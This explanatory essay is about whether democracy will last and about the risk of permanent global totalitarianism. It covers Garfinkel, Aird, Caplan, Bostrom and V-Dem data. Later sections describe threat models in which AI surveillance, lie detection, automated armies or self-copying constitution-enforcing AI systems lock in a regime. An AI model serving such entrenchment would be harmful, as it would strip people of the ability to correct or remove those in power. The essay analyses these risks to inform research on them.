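In his March 2021 Forum essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel asked how long democracy would last. He roughly defines a proper democracy as a state whose most important figures owe their positions, at least indirectly, to elections in which a large part of the population can vote and votes count more or less equally. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in Ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and vanished within about two centuries.

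Garfinkel then considers why democracy spread when it did, borrowing a theory from Acemoglu and Robinson. Elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, and they give in when revolt looks more dangerous than voting. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from voters, because a factory is harder to divide up than an estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Elites also gained from an educated workforce, which made public spending on schools easier to accept. Meanwhile, resisting democracy became riskier, because workers gathered in cities could form threatening crowds and states that needed mass armies had to worry about men who refused to serve.

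Full automation could undo most of this. If machines do all the work, strikes are pointless. If machines also do the fighting and policing, refusing conscription achieves nothing and protests don't threaten those in power. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few live on investments. Voters would then have more reason to demand redistribution, but elites would gain nothing from granting it. Garfinkel suggests that democracy may be flourishing only for the period between industrialisation and automation.

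He mentions two opposing effects. In a much richer world, elites might be less resistant to giving up half of what they own, and automated law enforcement and vote counting might protect democratic institutions from meddling (though the same tools could protect a dictatorship). He also admits that the theory cannot explain why India became a democracy and China did not. One commenter objected that the argument doesn't specifically support dictatorship, since a fairly large class of machine owners could rule together. Von Knebel (2026) takes up the same theme in *Tearing at the Seams*, arguing that modern democracy grew out of an unusual set of conditions that may not continue.

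Garfinkel estimated about a 4-in-5 chance that in a thousand years a substantially smaller share of people would live under proper democracy than in 2021, when the share was between 10% and 50%, depending on where one draws the line. He assumed that individual people would still more or less exist, number at least a million and largely govern themselves, so the estimate excludes extinction and any future in which AI systems are in charge. After reading the comments, he lowered the figure to 65%, which he called "mostly made-up".

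Aird commented on the evidence for the first figure. Democracy's record looks bad if judged by the share of past societies that were democratic. But it also matters how long trends tend to last once they have lasted two centuries, and Garfinkel had said only that such trends "often" reverse. Aird pointed out that 5% of a very large number of trends would still be "often", and he knew of some trends that had lasted much longer than two centuries. He thought it might make sense to stay nearer to 50/50 until someone had looked into it.

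He suggested that someone compile a dataset of social, moral, economic and political trends, classify them by how relevant they are to one another, and work out base rates for how long they persist. He guessed that a useful first pass would take about a week. Garfinkel liked the idea and suggested starting with well-documented times and places. The late Roman Empire, for example, would supply a lasting trend, the rise of Christianity, and a short-lived one, the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus. He also cautioned that historians may overlook or under-record short-lived trends in older periods, in which case a dataset built from their books would make trends look more durable than they were.

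A crude calculation gives an idea of what such a dataset might have to show. If we are observing a trend at a random point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least T more years after lasting t years is t / (t + T). A trend that has lasted 200 years would therefore have a 200/1,200, or one in six, chance of lasting another 1,000. The chance of a reversal would be about 83%, close to Garfinkel's first figure. The calculation ignores everything we know about democracy in particular, and it counts a trend that ended and later resumed as having ended. Still, if we judged only by how long trends last, 50/50 would mean that about half of all trends that reach two centuries last another ten. That seems high, although Aird was recommending caution in the absence of data, not proposing a base rate.

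Another reader questioned the choice of comparison. Autocracy is a recent exception if one includes the hunter-gatherer bands that preceded states, and if those bands were as egalitarian as some anthropologists believe. Democracy looks normal if one counts only industrialised states. Aird agreed that there is almost always more than one possible comparison and that choosing between them takes judgement, so a dataset alone would not have settled the matter.

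Aird also asked how bad the predicted outcome would be. To him it sounded like a 4-in-5 chance of something that might itself be an existential catastrophe, or might make another one more likely. Garfinkel agreed it was bad news, because democracies are on average much better for the people who live in them and probably consider a wider range of values in decisions with lasting consequences. Aird added that they may also be better at exchanging ideas and correcting mistaken ones. But Garfinkel did not think a dystopia had to follow. He said that most people already lived under dictatorships, and that the average person in Hanoi does not feel that life there is a catastrophe. Aird replied that even if Hanoi is not awful, a future resembling present-day Hanoi everywhere and for ever could very plausibly be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could have had something far better.

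He is right about that on Ord's definition, but Garfinkel had forecast something else. The share of people living in democracies could fall to 5% in a world of many rival dictatorships, some of which would later collapse. The forecast doesn't require a single regime, or one that lasts. Aird recorded it in his database of existential risk estimates under "somewhat less extreme outcomes", which seems the right place for it.

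### What the figures for 2025 add

By most measures, democracy has continued to decline since that exchange. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. They count 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic.

How far this sets the world back depends on whether countries are weighted by population. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. Weighted by population, it is back at its 1978 level and 30% below its 2003 peak. With every country counted equally, it is only back at its 1995 level and 10% below its 2012 peak. The population-weighted figure better describes what people live under, and populous countries such as India strongly affect it. The country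 average is more relevant to whether independent democracies would remain to resist a dictatorship that tried to spread.

Neither average measures how lasting the decline is. The index records how democratic a country is in a given year, not how hard it would be for the country to change course, and the decline covers about two decades. Nord and colleagues classify ten of the 18 countries becoming more democratic as "U-turns", which recovered after a period of autocratisation, though they cite Zambia as a sign of how fragile such recoveries can be. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, says the present wave is much slower than those of the twentieth century and typically doesn't reach the same levels of consolidation and violence. In 2021, Garfinkel thought the previous decade should make people somewhat more worried but should hardly change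 their forecasts for the next thousand years.

An earlier wave was worse, and it did not last either. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, recounts that nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators and occupying armies between the early 1920s and the early 1940s. Liberating even some of them took a war that killed more than seventy million people. That recovery depended on powerful states that the dictators had not conquered, and there would be no such states under a global regime.

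## Lock-in, surveillance and AI

A regime that later falls can still do permanent damage if it is in power when humanity makes a choice that later generations cannot undo. Aird allows for this in his own suggestion about how authoritarian rule harms the long-term future. He made it in a few sentences in the discussion about renaming the Forum's wiki entry.

Aird thought that authoritarian societies seem worse than democratic ones at developing new ideas and correcting errors, including moral catastrophes (grave wrongs that a society commits without seeing them as wrong). Mistaken values are then more likely to survive until somebody can make them permanent. Lock-in is more likely to be bad, because the values are wrong, or premature, because nobody has examined them properly. A long reflection also becomes less likely, because it needs people who are free to criticise the prevailing values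 and rulers who might give way. Aird stated only the beginning and end of this argument, and the step about mistaken values surviving is the most natural way to connect them. He called the idea very plausible but knew of no detailed write-up.

Suppose a government that forbids criticism of how it treats prisoners also writes the founding rules of the first settlements in space. Even if that government fell twenty years later, its rules could still shape everything that develops from those settlements.

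The claim about correcting errors needs the most support. The United States held elections for more than seventy years before it abolished slavery, and China's Communist Party abandoned Mao's economic policies without holding elections. Democracies may still correct moral errors faster on average, but Aird offered no evidence of how large the difference is. A long reflection might also need an authority strong enough to prevent anyone from taking irreversible steps too early, and some authoritarian states would be good at that.

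*Crucial questions for longtermists*, the 2020 list that Aird wrote for Convergence Analysis, raises several questions about lock-in but doesn't answer them. Aird focuses mainly on duration, asking how likely a global totalitarian or dystopian regime is to arise, and how likely it would be to last long enough to "represent or cause" an existential catastrophe. The word "cause" allows for a regime that eventually falls. He then asks which changes would raise the risk. The political changes he considers are moves towards world government and stronger or more centralised state power. The technologies are surveillance, AI for police or military use, genetic engineering, life extension, and other means of controlling people's values. For most of these, he also asks whether the same change would reduce other risks. Elsewhere in the list, he asks how important a long reflection is, what the process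 should involve and how to prepare for one.

### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Many of the same technologies and political changes appear in Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", the 2008 chapter whose risk factors Aird wanted his agenda to assess. In 2005, Caplan published extracts from a draft on the economics site Econlib. He begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

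Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If such regimes always collapse quickly, totalitarianism is probably not a global catastrophic risk, but if past ones were unlucky and future rulers could learn from their mistakes, it is among the most important risks to prevent.

He argues that a totalitarian state can last only if each generation of leaders wants to continue the system. But while freer countries exist, the state must keep up with them, so its scientists, officers and officials need contact with the outside world. The next leaders come from this group, whose members may lose faith in the system when they see how people live elsewhere. If the state closes itself off to keep them loyal, it falls behind and becomes easier to defeat.

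The dangerous technologies are therefore those that help solve the problem of succession. A ruler who never aged would need no successor, and a reliable loyalty test or genetic selection for obedience would make it easier to choose one. Caplan thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove both the threat of foreign armies and the example of other countries.

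One reader of the extracts objected that a world government would also deprive a would-be dictator of an external enemy, the usual excuse for extraordinary powers. This is a fair point about how such a regime might arise, though a ruler can always find enemies at home. North Korea is harder to explain on Caplan's account. Its rulers have passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, with a rich democracy across the border. The country is very poor, as Caplan would expect of a closed state, but falling behind has not brought the regime down.

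### Caplan's 5% and the other estimates

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated at Econlib (2008). This was his unconditional probability, given everything he knew at the time, and he acknowledged that it involved guesswork. He also estimated how the probability would change under four conditions, and Aird's database of existential risk estimates came to include those estimates.

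| If, during the next thousand years... | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| (no condition) | 5% |
| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| the same screening arrives with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| the number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The same screening technology lowers Caplan's estimate of the risk in one row and doubles it in the next, depending on who chooses the traits. The number of countries affects his estimate far more. A world totalitarian government more or less requires that number to fall to one, so his 5% overall estimate and his 25% estimate given political unification imply that he gave unification about a 20% chance (0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2).

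Others have thought unification much more likely. The database also records Brian Tomasik's estimate of 72% and Pablo Stafforini's of 70% that a "singleton of some sort", meaning a single highest decision-making authority, will eventually control Earth. Multiplying 70% by Caplan's 25% gives 17.5%. This calculation is rough, because a singleton could be an AI system or a democratic federation and these two estimates have no deadline, but it indicates how much the 5% depends on a guess about world politics.

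The 5% is also not quite an estimate of existential risk. A regime that lasted 1,500 years and then collapsed would count, although humanity might recover most of its potential. But the figure leaves out milder forms of permanent authoritarianism and short-lived regimes that lock in bad values before they fall.

Aird built the database because a few numbers seemed to be guiding major decisions, including his own career change. In the post that introduced it, Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates*, he worried that people were anchoring on one informal survey from 2008 and would soon do the same with Ord's figures. The evidence was thin, for example on dystopia. The version dated 20 May (Aird 2020) had no estimate for totalitarianism among its existential risks. It noted that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put numbers on many other dangers, believed nobody could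 quantify the chance that bad global governance would lead to their worst category of outcome. Ord's nearest entry was a 1 in 50 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from "other anthropogenic risks", a mixed category that includes nanotechnology.

Aird gave his own rough ranking in a comment below the post. He thought AI and engineered pandemics were probably the two biggest existential risks, and put stable, global authoritarianism in a group "probably roughly on par with climate change", along with nuclear weapons, natural pandemics and others. He did not give a probability. Ord's figure for climate change was about 0.1% by 2120. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century. That is several times Ord's figure, but the difference is not very large for guesses of this kind.

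Agreement between such figures is weak evidence. Aird warns on the database's front sheet that many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked to one another at length.

### Surveillance as a danger and a protection

In the agenda, Aird writes that mass surveillance, preventive policing, stronger global governance and world government might each make lasting authoritarianism more likely while making extinction or collapse less likely. He asks whether each is good or bad for the long-term future overall. He cites Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" on how such measures might protect against extinction or collapse.

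Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his best-known example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them, and punishing them afterwards would not help. To prevent disaster, a state would have to detect and stop almost every attempt in advance, which might mean watching everyone all the time. Since one country's failure could endanger the rest, governments would also need some way to enforce the rules everywhere.

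Bostrom's argument is conditional on the urn containing a black ball, which he does not claim it does, and he recognises that the same powers could serve a tyrant. His threshold for "devastation" is an event as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is well short of extinction and from which humanity might well recover. A longtermist should therefore be reluctant to accept a serious risk of permanent tyranny merely to prevent devastation in this sense.

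The balance depends on how bad the tyranny would be. Suppose a global surveillance system lowers the chance of extinction from 3% to 1% but raises the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 1% to 4%. If such rule would destroy 90% of the future's value, the added expected loss is 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027, which exceeds the gain of 0.02. If it would destroy only half, the loss is 0.015 and the system is worth having. (The calculation ignores the small chance that both would have happened.)

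Caplan warned at Econlib that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for something worse. His own figures do not settle whether he is right. He estimated a 25% chance of long-lasting totalitarianism in a united world and almost none in a divided one, and 25% is higher than Ord's estimate of all existential risk by 2120, about 17%. But Caplan's estimate covers a thousand years. If existential risk stayed at 17% in every century, which Ord does not predict, the total over a thousand years would be about 84%, and a world government that removed most of it could be the safer choice.

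The dilemma is less severe when a narrow measure can provide the protection. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a pathogen, and the government learns almost nothing from the screening about who supports the opposition. General monitoring of conversations and movements is far more useful politically. Aird's question about the net effect of "mass surveillance" would be easier to answer if he distinguished between the two.

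### What AI would change

Aird himself wrote little about how AI might make such a regime last. He linked the two most clearly in the 2020 list's question about AI for police and military purposes. The agenda mentions AI mainly in connection with war, through autonomous weapons and arms control, and its questions about authoritarianism mention surveillance but not AI. This was partly deliberate, since one of Aird's reasons for the agenda was that hardly any organisation studied these topics broadly rather than focusing on their overlap with AI.

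The more explicit arguments come from works on his reading list. The EA Forum's entry on totalitarianism summarises two of these works in a paragraph that another editor drafted. In his 2018 research agenda on AI governance, Allan Dafoe suggests that better lie detection, persuasion, autonomous weapons and surveillance could entrench totalitarian regimes and might tip democracies into totalitarianism. In a 2019 essay (which Aird listed under the name Tom Sittler), Tom Adamczewski suggests that AI could instead destabilise such regimes or help prevent them from arising.

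Dafoe's examples matter because every past dictator has needed the cooperation of many people. Informers can lie, soldiers can refuse to fire and censors can let banned material through. Machines that did these jobs would make the ruler less dependent on people's loyalty. A good enough lie detector could also help with Caplan's problem of succession by exposing an heir who had privately stopped believing.

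MacAskill takes this further in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, arguing that advanced AI could remove several of the things that have always made political arrangements temporary. People die, and their successors interpret the founding documents differently. An AI system that enforced a constitution could keep its goals unchanged, with copies stored in many places in case one failed or changed. If that worked, the yearly risk of collapse could fall close to zero, which the record of past regimes gives no reason to expect.

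The rulers would need an AI system that did what they intended for centuries, even in circumstances they had not foreseen, and any mistake in its goals would be as hard to correct as the goals themselves. In its 2024 article *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours similarly expects a regime trying to lock itself in to face serious technical challenges, as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. It does not think such outcomes particularly likely, but it does not dismiss them. It adds that if AI systems come to deserve moral consideration, an oppressive state could deny them any protection and use them in ways that make them suffer, a possibility that Caplan's chapter does not consider.

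*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, discusses a more immediate weakness of surveillance, which is that it raises false alarms and misses threats. In a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 of whom are plotting against the government, a system that correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else would flag 9,900 plotters and 999,900 innocent people. Only about one in a hundred flagged people would be a real threat, and 100 plotters would escape notice.

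A brutal government might arrest all million people. That would be expensive, and it would give a million families a reason to hate the regime. If some of the innocent were generals and ministers, the arrests would also frighten people whose support the ruler needs. A second check, if it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first, would narrow the group to 9,801 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so about half would be real threats. But the two checks together would miss 199 plotters, which may be enough for a coup. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because people who know they are being watched learn what to hide, and a careful plotter may look innocent to both systems.

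These limits apply most strongly to a regime that still depends on people. A ruler with a loyal automated army could miss many more plotters and still keep power, since 199 civilian plotters would have little chance against it. AI surveillance alone therefore seems a weak way to make a regime permanent, and automated force a more worrying one.

### The dispute over permanence

Miller, who had raised the question of permanence on the Forum in 2022, doubted that technology favours rulers so consistently. He said in the discussion that new technologies have often allowed new forms of resistance and rebellion as well as of political control. He suspected that many people who worry about such a state are picturing present-day China with much stronger AI, and that they misunderstand China. He thought the Communist Party had been more flexible over the past century than most liberal democracies,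 moving from Mao's central planning through Deng's liberalisation to Xi's nationalism.

One commenter replied that the Party's policies change but its "underlying logic of unlimited power" does not, and that its adaptations have included famines, purges and forced labour camps. The two positions are partly about different things, since Miller's examples are evidence against the lock-in of particular policies, while the commenter was describing the persistence of a group in power. Flexibility may even help a ruling party survive.

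Whether such a regime would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether it could ever make real moral progress. China's record gives some reason for hope, but the largest change in Miller's list came only after Mao died. That fits Caplan's account, and it suggests that an ageless ruler, or an AI system that enforced a dead ruler's wishes, would prevent authoritarian states from correcting themselves in the way they most often have, after a ruler's death.

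Another commenter conceded that stable totalitarianism is not very plausible with present-day technology, but worried that future inventions could favour central power even more, much as radio and modern bureaucracy helped make totalitarianism possible in the twentieth century. This argument is hard to refute because it relies on inventions nobody has seen. It also gives no reason to expect the advantage to last, since later inventions could favour rebels. A regime that wanted to be permanent might therefore have to control invention itself, which it could safely do only if it had no rivals to keep up with.
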